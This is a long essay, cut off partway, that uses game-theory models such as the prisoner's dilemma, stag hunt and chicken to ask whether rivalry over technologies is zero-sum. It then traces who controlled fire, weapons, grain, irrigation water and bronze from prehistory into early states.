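# Zero-sum and non-zero-sum competition over powerful technologies, and who gained control of them in history

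## Zero-sum and non-zero-sum games, and three meanings of control

Competition over technology is rivalry between states, firms, classes or other groups to develop a powerful technology, possess it, or keep it from others. A contest is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, so no agreement can benefit both and the rivals have nothing to negotiate about. It is non-zero-sum if some outcomes are better, or worse, for all sides together, which can give them something to negotiate about. Rivals often find it hard to tell which kind of contest they are in. Who ends up controlling the technology is a separate question, and "control" can mean several things.

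Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One example, with two states and a single technology, introduces the parts that matter here.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of two or more players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number representing how good the player considers the result, and a player may care about things other than money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives feeling guilt and "being the winner" as examples.

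An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It can still be a bad outcome for everyone.

Chess is zero-sum, and so, in effect, is dividing a fixed pile of money. In such a game, a player can safely assume that the opponent wants to do them as much harm as possible, because one player's loss is the other's gain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) was the pioneering work of game theory, therefore advised each player to pick the option whose worst result is best. In games that are not zero-sum, following that advice can make players miss gains that both could have had.

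Suppose that states A and B can each develop the same new technology. If they share it, each gets 60. If one races ahead while the other keeps to sharing, the racer monopolises the technology and gets 80, and the other gets 20. If both race, they duplicate each other's work and spend heavily on guarding it, and each gets 40. The numbers are invented; billions of dollars a year will do as a unit. The total is 120 when the states share, 100 under a monopoly and 80 in a race, so the game is not zero-sum. (Totals like these need a common unit such as money, because standard game theory does not compare one player's satisfaction with another's.)

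### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

In each table A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B shares | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B shares, A gets 60 by sharing and 80 by racing. If B races, A gets 20 by sharing and 40 by racing. A gains 20 by racing either way, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 40, although both would get 60 if they shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whether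 or not the other confesses.

Now change one number. Suppose the technology works poorly without the other state's engineers and customers, so that a monopolist gets only 50.

| Stag hunt | B shares | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 60, 60 | 20, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 20 | 40, 40 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Cooperation is each side's best choice only if it expects the other to cooperate. The game has two equilibria, sharing and racing, and both states prefer sharing but can still end up racing. If A thinks B is equally likely to share or race, A can expect an average of 40 from sharing and 45 from racing, so it races out of caution, even though it has nothing to gain from cheating. A would also race if it followed Von Neumann and Morgenstern's advice, because the worst result of sharing is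 20 and the worst result of racing is 40.

In the last game, the monopolist's payoff is 80 again, and a race between the two states is likely to end in a disaster that leaves each with 10.

| Chicken | B shares | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, 20 | 10, 10 |

In chicken, each side wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome is that neither does. If A is certain to race, B does better to yield and get 20 than to race and get 10. There are two equilibria, and in each, one state races and the other yields. *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of a parent asked to help with refreshments for a school party. The parent would like someone else to bring them, but would rather bring everything than have no party.

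The remedy depends on the game. In a stag hunt, each state may only need to see that the other is really sharing. In chicken, the danger is that both states try to look as if they will never yield. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither reassurance nor a show of resolve helps, because a state that knows its rival will share has a better chance to monopolise.

### Repetition

States seldom interact only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the military budgets of rival powers as a case that a repeated game describes better than a single one. The key quantity in a repeated game is the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period compared with this one.

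Let each state share until the other races once, and then race for ever after. Sharing for ever is worth 60 + 60δ + 60δ² and so on, which adds up to 60/(1 − δ). A state that races now gets 80 once and 40 in every later period, worth 80 + 40δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ), sharing is at least as good if

60 ≥ 80(1 − δ) + 40δ, that is, if δ ≥ (80 − 60)/(80 − 40) = 0.5.

A player who cheats gains an extra 20 today but loses 20 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses are worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. Racing forever is the harshest possible threat, so nothing within the game can sustain permanent sharing if the discount factor is below 0.5.

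The discount factor can also represent the probability that there will be a next period, with almost no change to the mathematics. A state that expects the winner of a technology race to dominate permanently sees little future in which anyone could punish it, so its discount factor is close to 0 however patient its leaders are. A known final period also undermines cooperation. Both states will race in that period, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In experiments, however, people tend to cooperate until the last few rounds.

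Passing the threshold makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing forever remains an equilibrium at any discount factor. To see how much the threshold explains, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. By the fifteenth game, 53% of players cooperated in the opening round where the discount factor was high enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 17% where it was not. In the first game the figures were 51% and 34%, so with experience people mainly learned to stop cooperating where the discount factor was too low to sustain it.

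A stricter test predicts behaviour somewhat better than the 0.5 threshold, which doesn't reflect how badly a state does if it shares while its rival races. If A thinks B is equally likely to follow the share-until-betrayed strategy or to race from the start, A needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 for sharing to be worth the risk. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that opening cooperation reached 63% by the fifteenth game where games passed the equivalent test, compared with 20% in games that failed it. Some games that passed still had little cooperation.

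### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far, each state has cared only about its own payoff. If each instead subtracts *w* times its rival's payoff from its own, the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma becomes (20 + 40*w*)/(40 + 20*w*). The relative weight *w* is how much a state minds its rival's gain, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as an equal loss of its own).

| *w* | Both share | Monopolise | Rival monopolises | Both race | Discount factor needed |
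|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 75 | 0 | 30 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 70 | −20 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 65 | −40 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | −60 | 0 | 1 |

At *w* = 1 the two states' payoffs cancel in every outcome, so the game is zero-sum. Sharing is worth no more than racing, and no discount factor below 1 is enough to sustain sharing. The technology and the money it brings in are the same as before, and only the governments' preferences are different. Competition over the same technology can therefore be zero-sum or non-zero-sum, depending on what the players want.

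The stag hunt and chicken also change. In the stag hunt above, once *w* passes 0.25, a state would rather monopolise than share with a willing partner, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, a weight above one seventh makes each state prefer the disaster to being the one that yields.

International relations scholars have long argued about how much states mind their rivals' gains. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, proposed in 1988 that a state values its own payoff minus *k* times its rival's lead. This is the same rule on a different scale, with *w* = *k*/(1 + *k*), so a *k* of 1 corresponds to a *w* of 0.5. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that Grieco had left out what happens if the parties do not cooperate. A state facing certain destruction will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Lieshout also showed that the formula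 allows more cooperation than Grieco's pessimism suggests. With *k* at 0.7, a state that gets 25 from a deal while its partner gets 60 still comes out ahead by 0.5.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but matters much less if the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The underlying game also makes a difference in the example. At *w* = 0.5, sharing needs a discount factor of 0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma but only 0.5 in the stag hunt.

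*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) treats this whole argument as beside the point because states bargain over divisible goods, and any division that gives one side more gives the other less. That is right about dividing the 120, but it leaves out A and B's common interest in having 120 to divide rather than 80.

### Access, gains and power

The payoffs in the example go to states, and most of a state's inhabitants may see little of them. Control of a technology can mean access (who can use it), gains (who receives the wealth or benefit from it), or power (who can command others because of it). Suppose a dry valley has only one well. Everyone may draw water from it, but the owner may keep most of the valley's surplus by charging for each bucket, and if the owner can turn people away, they will probably do as the owner says. Access is broad here, because most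 of the population has it, while gains and power are narrow, because a small group holds them.

Access and gains can clearly grow for everyone at once, but people have long disputed whether power can. The political scientist James Read traced this dispute from Thucydides to the present in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (2011). Thomas Hobbes took the zero-sum view. He argued that equal powers cancel out where people contend, so power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another". The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, thought wealth was zero-sum too. Robert Gilpin, a modern theorist of international relations, held that power is zero-sum but wealth is not. In his view, two states may both grow richer, but only the effect on their relative positions matters politically, which amounts to a *w* near 1. William Riker acknowledged that common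 advantages exist, but recommended treating even democratic politics as pure conflict so that analysts could concentrate on how to win.

The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued against the zero-sum view by comparing power to bank credit. Depositors who trust a bank enable it to lend, which enlarges the economy. Similarly, citizens who trust a government enable it to do things that nobody could do before, and a collapse of trust can reduce everyone's power, much as a bank run destroys credit. Read considers this the fullest case against the zero-sum view but sees a large gap in it, because it explains how a society's total power grows without explaining who gets it. A new tyranny could therefore count as a great creation of power.

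Two shorter arguments seem to me stronger.

David Baldwin pointed out that two actors can gain influence over each other at the same time, as when two countries come to depend on each other. Mark Haugaard argued that fair elections increase total power because the losers keep a real chance of winning next time. By the same reasoning, the benefit disappears where one side always loses. Read concludes that the zero-sum view cannot account for the mixture of conflict and cooperation in most political life, but that nobody has yet worked out a full alternative. A good one would have to explain slavery and oligarchy as well as democracy, and identify who holds any added power.

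Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "power". Power *to* do something, such as cure a disease, can grow for everybody, and it is mostly covered by the other two kinds of control, access and gains. Power *over* other people is harder for everyone to gain at once, because when A commands B on some matter, B usually has less say in it. It is therefore the most likely of the three kinds of control to be zero-sum, though Baldwin's and Haugaard's cases are exceptions. As a result, rivals may fight over a technology even when it would make all of them richer.

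Power also makes promises unreliable. A commitment problem arises when a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because nothing could stop one side from breaking it later. If a new technology will make A much stronger next year, B has little reason today to rely on A's promise to keep sharing, and may prefer to race or fight while it still can.

One partial remedy is a deposit that a cheat forfeits. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) applies the idea to games with a known end, where cooperation would otherwise unravel. The deposit must be at least as large as the temptation to cheat in the final period, which is 20 in the example, and neither patience nor a longer game lowers that minimum. Between states, it would be hard to find a holder whom both sides trust and who could refuse to return the deposit to a cheat.

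### Two claims about the historical record

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the bomb was first used in war, George Orwell argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend to be ages of despotism, and that when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the flintlock musket, which was effective but simple enough to make almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could resist. Orwell thought every later advance in weapons had favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries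 over the rest. By his count, five states could wage war on the grand scale in 1939, and three in 1945.

Orwell offered the rule only as generally true and expected exceptions. The rule also combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. A cheap rifle may help a weak country keep out a strong one, and it may help subjects resist their own ruler. Abyssinia, one of Orwell's examples of a country that rifles helped to fight for its independence, was an empire, and keeping foreigners out did not give its people a say in government.

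The other, more hopeful claim comes from *Nonzero* (1999), in which the American journalist Robert Wright argued that history moves towards more and larger non-zero-sum games. Better communication and transport let people gain from dealing with others they could not reach before, and societies organised to collect those gains outlast those that are not. War contributes to this trend because a common enemy gives people a reason to cooperate and well-governed societies tend to win. Wright did not claim that the gains must reach everyone.

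The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that weapons have also grown more lethal throughout history, yet nobody calls that humanity's destiny. He expected cooperation to level off where people enjoy having more than before as much as they enjoy having more than their neighbours. In the terms of the example, this means *w* stays above 0 however much there is to share.

One technology could fit both Orwell's rule, which is about power, and Wright's thesis, which is mainly about gains, if it made most people richer while giving a few command over them. Orwell's rule is easier to test. Cases where secure despots held cheap dominant weapons would count against it, as would cases where ordinary people kept their political power even though the dominant weapons were costly. Wright's thesis is hard to refute with any single case because it allows for long setbacks. The most direct evidence on it is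 whether rivals who could have shared a technology did so, and for how long.

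## Fire and hand weapons, to about 10,000 BC

Fire is the oldest technology for which we can ask whether rivals shared it. A group that had fire could share it with its neighbours or keep them away. The evidence suggests that hominins, the branch of the apes that includes modern humans and their extinct relatives, used fire long before they could make it.

### From using fire to making it

Some of the oldest good evidence of fire use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) examined the bones of small mammals left in the cave in owl pellets. They tested the bones with infrared spectroscopy, which detects how strong heat changes bone mineral, and under a blue lamp that makes burnt bone glow. In the older of two layers, between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old, all 32 white and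 grey bones showed burning in both tests. The bones lay about 30 metres inside the cave, too deep for a wildfire to reach, so the team concluded that hominins had carried fire in. The hominins probably took it from wildfires outside and kept it going until it burnt out. Researchers have found no sign of cooking in the cave.

Fire may still have been rare. *The discovery of fire by humans* (Gowlett, 2016) estimates that there are hundreds of archaeological finds from between two and one million years ago, at most five of which preserve evidence of burning. Ash and charcoal disappear easily, which explains part of the gap. But *Middle Pleistocene fire use* (MacDonald, Scherjon and colleagues, 2021) notes that archaeologists have recovered millions of stone tools of roughly the same age from the other side of the hills around Wonderwerk, but no heated pieces. Michael Chazan, a co-author of the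 2026 study, had earlier found this hard to reconcile with an important role for fire.

The earliest known fire-making is much later. At Barnham, a disused clay pit in Suffolk, England, archaeologists found sediment baked by fires about 415,000 years ago, flint handaxes shattered by heat, and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint. As Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025) explains, pyrite is rare in the region, so the team proposed that someone had brought it there to light fires. Before this find, the oldest evidence of fire-making came from Neanderthal sites in France and was about 50,000 years old.

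The case is circumstantial, because neither the flint nor the pyrite has scars from striking, but several archaeologists outside the project find it convincing. Nobody has found human bones at Barnham, but the palaeontologist Chris Stringer infers from a skull of about the same age, found at another English site, that the fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals (Davis, *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*).

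Traces of fire become far more common from about 400,000 years ago. MacDonald and colleagues list heated bones in a Portuguese cave from 400,000 years ago, hearths in a Spanish cave from 350,000, regular burning at Tabun Cave in Israel from 350,000 to 320,000, and heated tools and bones at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco from 300,000. Gowlett notes that more than half a million finds at the Caune de l'Arago in southern France include nothing burnt from before 400,000 years ago. The change was uneven. An archaeologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* (2025) contrasts these sites with Atapuerca in Spain, a well-studied site with layers of similar age but no evidence of fire.

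### Did groups learn fire from one another?

MacDonald and colleagues interpret the pattern of fire use as the first clear case of widespread cultural diffusion in human evolution, meaning that a skill passed from one population to the next by learning. They also consider three other explanations.

If separate groups had each invented regular fire use, it should have appeared after a change that affected them all, most likely in the climate. But a very severe glaciation had ended before traces of fire became more common, and the sites with good evidence from 400,000 to 300,000 years ago include both cool and warm conditions. A genetic change would have spread too slowly through so many populations. Migration is faster, but the ancestors of Neanderthals and of modern humans had already separated and still lived on different continents, so no single population could have carried fire everywhere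 by replacing the rest. Handaxes, which probably spread with migrants, took roughly a million years to get from Africa to Europe.

Genetic studies show that these populations met and interbred, at least occasionally. MacDonald and colleagues also argue that a group might have tolerated strangers at its fire because keeping them away took more effort than exclusive use was worth, especially since an extra person by the fire takes nothing from those already there. If they are right, fire spread because groups lost little by sharing it, and no agreement was necessary.

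Timing is a weakness in the argument. Regular fire use appeared between 400,000 and 350,000 years ago, a span of about 2,000 generations, and MacDonald and colleagues concede that dating errors are too large to distinguish learning from migration by speed alone. The finds at Barnham have also revived the case for repeated invention. Dennis Sandgathe, an archaeologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, accepts that Barnham's inhabitants made fire. But he argues in Scientific American's *Ancient humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than scientists realized* that hominins must have discovered and forgotten the technique many times, because dozens of other sites from the period have produced no pyrite. Marie Soressi of Leiden University, in Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, also thinks the technique could easily have been lost when so few people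 were alive. The two views are compatible if the use of fire spread widely while the skill of making it was repeatedly lost and reinvented.

None of this evidence shows who controlled the technology. A burnt flint can show that somebody had a fire, but not whether everyone in the camp could use it, or whether the neighbours learned the technique by invitation, by spying or by taking captives.

### Groups without fire

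Every human society eventually gained control of fire, however it spread. The Dutch sociologist Johan Goudsblom described three stages, in which at first no group controlled fire, then some did, and finally all did. In *Long-Term Processes in the History of Humanity*, the translation of a 1988 lecture, Goudsblom (2023) admitted that only the last stage rests on direct evidence and that the first two are plausible reconstructions. Control of fire became a monopoly of the human species, shared by all human societies, and shifted the balance of power against other animals.

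Rivalry over fire was possible only in the middle stage, when some groups had fire and others did not. Goudsblom (2012), in *Energy and Civilisation*, argued that fire made groups more productive and formidable, but also more destructive and vulnerable. They were more vulnerable partly because people used to cooked food came to depend on fuel. A group without fire next to such neighbours had to acquire it, join them, move away or risk dying out. Goudsblom's scheme is consistent with any mixture of these outcomes, from teaching to violent displacement. Several separate populations survived, each with fire, which is evidence against displacement on the scale of continents. However, small bands could have wiped each other out without leaving traces archaeologists could recognise.

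In 2020 McCauley, Collard and Sandgathe surveyed ethnographic writings on 93 recent hunter-gatherer groups, several of which did not know how to make fire when ethnographers described them. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) describes how some of these groups managed. The Onge and the Yuquí collected natural fire and kept it burning for as long as they could, and anyone whose fire went out borrowed a burning stick from a neighbour. The Warlpiri relied entirely on factory-made matches. The northern Aché had forgotten the traditional methods, though the southern Aché had not. The Sirionó remembered that they had once made fire by friction, and when all their fires went out, they raided nearby settlements for more.

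People lose almost nothing by giving away a burning stick, so the Sirionó raids probably reflect bad relations with the neighbours more than any shortage of fire. Borrowing fire benefits both sides over time, because today's lender may need a light next month.

That insurance may have mattered a great deal. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues modelled an isolated Neanderthal group that could light campfires only from wildfires. The number of people with the necessary skills shrinks by a constant proportion for as long as the group goes without fire, and returns to its maximum each time the group uses a wildfire. If the number falls below one, the skill is lost. If half the experts die or forget every five years, eight experts dwindle to one in 15 years and 16 experts in 20, so doubling their number adds only five years. One unusually long gap between wildfires can therefore end the skill even in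 a group that started with many experts. In the model, irregular gaps had by far the strongest effect on whether the skill was lost, and the number of experts had the weakest.

At seven sites from the Neanderthals' time, burnt stone tools are more common in layers from warmer periods, when lightning started more fires, than in layers from colder ones, when people presumably needed fire more. The model supports a disputed explanation of this pattern. Because it assumes that groups cannot borrow or steal an ember, it also shows how much a group could lose by having no neighbours to get fire from.

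### The hearth as a shared good

Somebody in a camp has to fetch fuel and watch the fire. Gowlett suggests that this encouraged a division of labour, with some people guarding slow-burning material while others looked for food. MacDonald and colleagues link gathering fuel to cooperation within the group, citing Twomey's 2014 argument that fire could have helped human cooperation to evolve. Maintaining a campfire is a lot of work for one person, and free riders can enjoy it without helping. People who shared the work would have had fire more reliably, making them more likely to survive and have children.

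Suppose that tending a fire for a night takes 6 units of effort and gives each of six people a benefit worth 3 units. Someone who tends it alone has a net loss of 3. Two people sharing the work break even, and six sharing it have a net gain of 2 each. But if the other five will tend the fire anyway, the sixth does better to stay idle and gain 3. If everyone idles, there is no fire and nobody gains anything, which makes this a six-player prisoner's dilemma.

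Repetition helps the camp as it helped the two states, because the others can stop tending the fire if someone shirks. An idler then gains 3 once and nothing afterwards, while sharing the work brings each person 2 every night. Sharing is therefore worthwhile at any discount factor of at least 1/3, lower than the 0.5 the two states needed. The others can also send the idler away from the fire. Family ties help too. A lone tender loses 3 but gives the other five a total of 15, so a parent who values the others' gains at least a fifth as much as their own would be willing to do all the work.

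Those remedies also complicate Twomey's account. Families who already looked after one another could have kept a fire going without any new capacity for cooperation. Fire may therefore have rewarded existing cooperation rather than produced it, and hearths alone cannot show whether fire or cooperation came first.

### Did the fire-makers have power?

McCauley and colleagues also found that in some groups that could make fire, very few people knew how. Those few might seem to have had power over others who needed fire.

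Fire is much harder to withhold. A burning stick can start a new fire that doesn't depend on whoever lit the first. A group needs an expert only when every fire within reach has gone out, and many groups in the survey preferred to preserve fire, even carrying it between camps. People can also learn the skill by watching an expert. MacDonald and colleagues report that accounts described fire-making as a task for men in only 5 of the 93 groups, and fire-tending as a task for women in only 10, so there was little specialisation.

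Someone who could make fire might have had leverage over an isolated band in winter for a night or two. But where people could borrow fire from neighbours, knowing how to make it would have been a poor basis for lasting power, even if few others knew how. The survey doesn't test this directly, because it covered how, when and where people made fires rather than who obeyed whom.

### Weapons and would-be rulers

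Weapons more directly affect who can command others. Among chimpanzees, a strong male with allies can dominate a group. Many mobile foragers have no comparable ruler, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that they actively prevent anyone from becoming one. When a man boasts, gives orders or tries to take more than his share of the meat, the others mock him, disobey him or move away, and in extreme cases they kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

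In *Zoon Politikon* (2015), Boehm, the economist Herbert Gintis and the primatologist Carel van Schaik gave weapons a central place in the explanation. Spears made for hunting could also kill a person from a distance or by surprise, so superior strength no longer protected a bully, and leaders had to persuade rather than rely on force. They argue that this lasted until people could accumulate material wealth. The argument resembles Orwell's rule about cheap weapons, applied to a period long before states existed.

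Weapons might have made it worthwhile for a group to act against a bully. Suppose, using the hearth numbers, that six people would each gain 3 by getting rid of him. If injuries from an unarmed fight would mean a total loss of 24, or 4 each, they are better off putting up with him. If spears reduce the loss to 6, or 1 each, they each gain 2 by acting together. Each would still prefer to let the others take the risk, so the coalition has the same free-rider problem as the campfire.

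Some ethnography fits the idea that people used weapons to restrain leaders. James Woodburn, an anthropologist who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, observed in 1982 that a man who antagonised others could be shot in his sleep or ambushed in the bush, and had no effective protection. A wooden spear tip from Clacton in England dates from about 400,000 years ago. Archaeologists long dated the complete spears from Schöningen in Germany to about 300,000 years ago, but they may be closer to 200,000 years old. These spears are evidence of hunting, but whether anyone used them to restrain a leader is a guess based on recent foragers.

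Critics have several reasons to doubt that weapons made early human societies more equal. Chimpanzee coalitions overthrow leading males, and sometimes kill them, without spears, and female bonobos band together against aggressive males, so this kind of resistance does not require weapons. Weapons can also help a ruler's supporters as much as his opponents. And similar weapons existed in very unequal societies. The Tlingit and Haida of the north-west coast of North America had hereditary nobles and slaves, although they lived by fishing, hunting and gathering and fought with clubs, daggers and bows before Europeans brought guns. Even where foragers had no chief, the equality Boehm described was often mainly among adult men, who owned most of the weapons.

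Scholars also dispute which recent foragers resemble those of the Ice Age. Boehm excluded settled, hierarchical groups like those of the north-west coast as unrepresentative. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki, in *Human Social Organization During the Late Pleistocene* (2022), replied that some Ice Age people probably lived in large, settled and unequal communities too, especially where food was abundant and predictable. Rising seas have since covered many of the coasts where archaeologists might look for them. At Sunghir in Russia, mourners buried two children about 34,000 years ago with more than 10,000 ivory beads. The burial may point to inherited rank, but it doesn't prove that the children's family had authority over others.

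The north-west coast is the hardest case for the thesis because its people had both easily made weapons and rulers. They could dry and store salmon, and a chief who controlled good fishing places could reward supporters. A spear makes it dangerous to rule by personal strength alone, but it is much less useful against someone who can feed a band of armed followers.

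## Grain, metal, gunpowder and print, 10,000 BC to 1750

Grain could feed a ruler's followers, as dried salmon did on the north-west coast, but on a far larger scale. After people in the Middle East began to farm, around 10,000 BC, some technologies were much easier than others for rulers to tax or reserve for themselves. This depended largely on whether a ruler could find and hold something people could not do without, such as a granary or a canal.

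### Grain and the tax collector

A theory that goes back at least to Adam Smith holds that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and that this surplus fed the first rulers, soldiers and officials. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that the kind of crop mattered more than the amount. Cereals ripen at a known time, so farmers must harvest them within a short period and store them for the rest of the year. A tax collector who arrives after the harvest finds a year's food in one place, dry and compact enough to carry away. Cassava, a tropical root, can stay in the ground until a family wants it and rots soon after they dig it up. Roots are also heavy to transport because they are about 70% water.

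A ruler can tax farmers before they have a surplus. If he takes grain from farmers who have only just enough, the population shrinks, and those who remain each have more land and grow more. Eventually they can feed themselves and pay the tax. Without a tax, better harvests tend to increase the population rather than produce a lasting surplus.

Mayshar and colleagues also built a model in which bandits can steal grain but not roots. Suppose a family can grow 100 units of grain or 70 of cassava, and bandits would take 40 of the grain. The family would keep only 60 units of grain, so it plants cassava. If a ruler keeps the bandits away and takes 20 in tax, the family keeps 80, so it plants grain and both sides gain. Taxation is therefore not zero-sum here, though the ruler could take almost 30 before the family gave up grain. If cassava yielded 95, he could take at most 5, which might not pay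 for his soldiers. The model therefore predicts states where grain has a large advantage over roots, rather than wherever land is rich. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar called productive root crops "a curse of plenty" because they prevented states from forming and impeded economic development, though farmers who escaped taxes by growing them might have disagreed.

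The model assumes the ruler keeps his promise about the tax, but he faces a commitment problem because he could take 60 instead of 20 once the grain is in the store. If the family then grew only cassava, he would lose 20 in every later year, so he gains from keeping his word only if his discount factor is at least 2/3. A ruler who expects his enemies to overthrow him next year has little reason to take only 20.

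To test the theory, Mayshar and colleagues used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, the anthropologist George Murdock's database of pre-industrial societies. It grades political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that relied on cereals ranked 0.7 of a level higher than others. But the causation could run the other way, since rulers may have made their subjects grow grain. The team therefore made a second estimate, using only the part of crop choice predicted by how many more calories the local climate would yield from cereals than from roots. On this estimate, cereals raised hierarchy by more than one level, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. The overall productivity of the land had no significant effect. Cereal growers also paid heavier taxes, though this result rests on only 56 societies.

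Most of the *Atlas* describes societies in the first half of the twentieth century, thousands of years after the first states, so the study also used older evidence. In AD 450, states tended to occupy regions that had wild relatives of cereals but none of root crops. After 1500, ships carried crops between the Americas and the rest of the world, and hierarchy increased where the new crops favoured cereals over roots, but not where they only made land more productive. Evidence from archaeological sites showed a similar pattern among the first farmers.

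*The Origin of the State* (Cook, Duprey and colleagues, 2023), a replication of the paper with the same title, reproduced the main *Atlas* results but found them fragile. Capping the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage halved the estimated effect, which was then no longer statistically significant. Among societies that farmed, heavier reliance on farming went with more hierarchy whether the crop was grain or roots. In one version with controls for climate, productive land predicted hierarchy and cereals did not, which fits the old theory. The replication re-examined only the *Atlas* results, so its criticism doesn't apply to the tests on older states and new crops.

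Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, tried to establish which came first. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how often each trait appeared or disappeared along the branches. In their model, states and taxation emerged only among grain growers. States appeared at twice the rate in societies with intensive farming, the supposed source of the surplus. But societies that already had a state took up intensive farming at six times the rate of those that did not, so it was at least as likely to be a result of states as a cause. Societies with states also abandoned non-grain crops much faster than others did, as we would expect if states favoured crops that were easy to tax. The tax data cover only 83 societies, and neighbours may have copied traits from one another in ways that a language tree cannot capture.

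The rule also has exceptions. Fourteen of the 90 states in Opie and Atkinson's sample depended mainly on other crops, usually roots or tubers, and most of these states were in tropical Africa. Some archaeologists also count the kingdoms of Hawaii before European contact as states, and their staple was taro, another root.

Hawaii, where farmers had nowhere else to go, better fits a different explanation, that states form where it is hard to leave. *The Origins of States* describes research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who compared the fertility of each patch of land with that of its surroundings. They found that states tended to form where good land was surrounded by poor land, as in the Nile valley. Foragers could walk away from a bully, but a farmer who left such a valley would have lost most of his income. Both this explanation and the one about grain can be true, because a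 ruler needs something to take and people who stay to produce it.

### Who holds the water

Much of Hawaii's taro grew in irrigated ponds, and chiefs could control the land and water even if they could not store the crop. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl Wittfogel proposed the general theory that large dams and canals in dry countries required masses of labourers under central direction, and that the officials who directed them became the core of a despotic state.

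Archaeologists have since found that states in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico existed well before large-scale irrigation. Irrigation also does not always require a despot. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described systems around Valencia in Spain that farmers had run for centuries, electing their own officials and fining those who took water out of turn.

Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) asked in *Irrigation and Autocracy* whether irrigation favoured autocracy after states had formed. Whoever controls a canal's gates can cut off water to a disobedient village. Officials can also judge from the water supply how much a field ought to yield. In Egypt, they could estimate the harvest and set taxes from the height of the Nile flood. With rain-fed farming, "nobody can own the rain", as Haber writes in *Where Does Democracy Thrive*.

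Bentzen and colleagues measured each country's potential dependence on irrigation as the share of its arable land where irrigation could more than double the yield. The share is 100% in Egypt and zero in Britain. Because the measure is based on climate and geography, it does not reflect people's decisions about where to build canals. Countries that depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic today than countries with rain-fed farming, on a 21-point scale. In an earlier version of the analysis, the gap was almost ten points before the team limited comparisons to countries on the same continent.

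Dry river valleys are concentrated in the Middle East and Central Asia, where countries have much else in common, including oil. Controlling for oil production shrank the gap but did not remove it. The idea that rulers can gain power by controlling water is more plausible than the exact figure of six points.

Haber regards storable, rain-fed cereals as good for democracy, because a family can grow them efficiently on a small farm without anyone's permission. Mayshar and colleagues argue that the same storability makes cereals easy to tax. Both may be right, since a society can have a state strong enough to collect taxes and still have many independent farmers with a say in how the state spends the money. Grain made it possible for a small group to hold power, and farmers found it harder to bargain with a ruler who also controlled the water.

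### Bronze, iron and the stirrup

Bronze is mostly copper, with about 10% tin. Tin is rare, and many Bronze Age states had to import it from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. A ship that sank off Uluburun in southern Turkey around 1300 BC carried about ten tonnes of copper and one of tin, enough to equip a small army. A ruler who controlled such cargoes could decide who had metal weapons.

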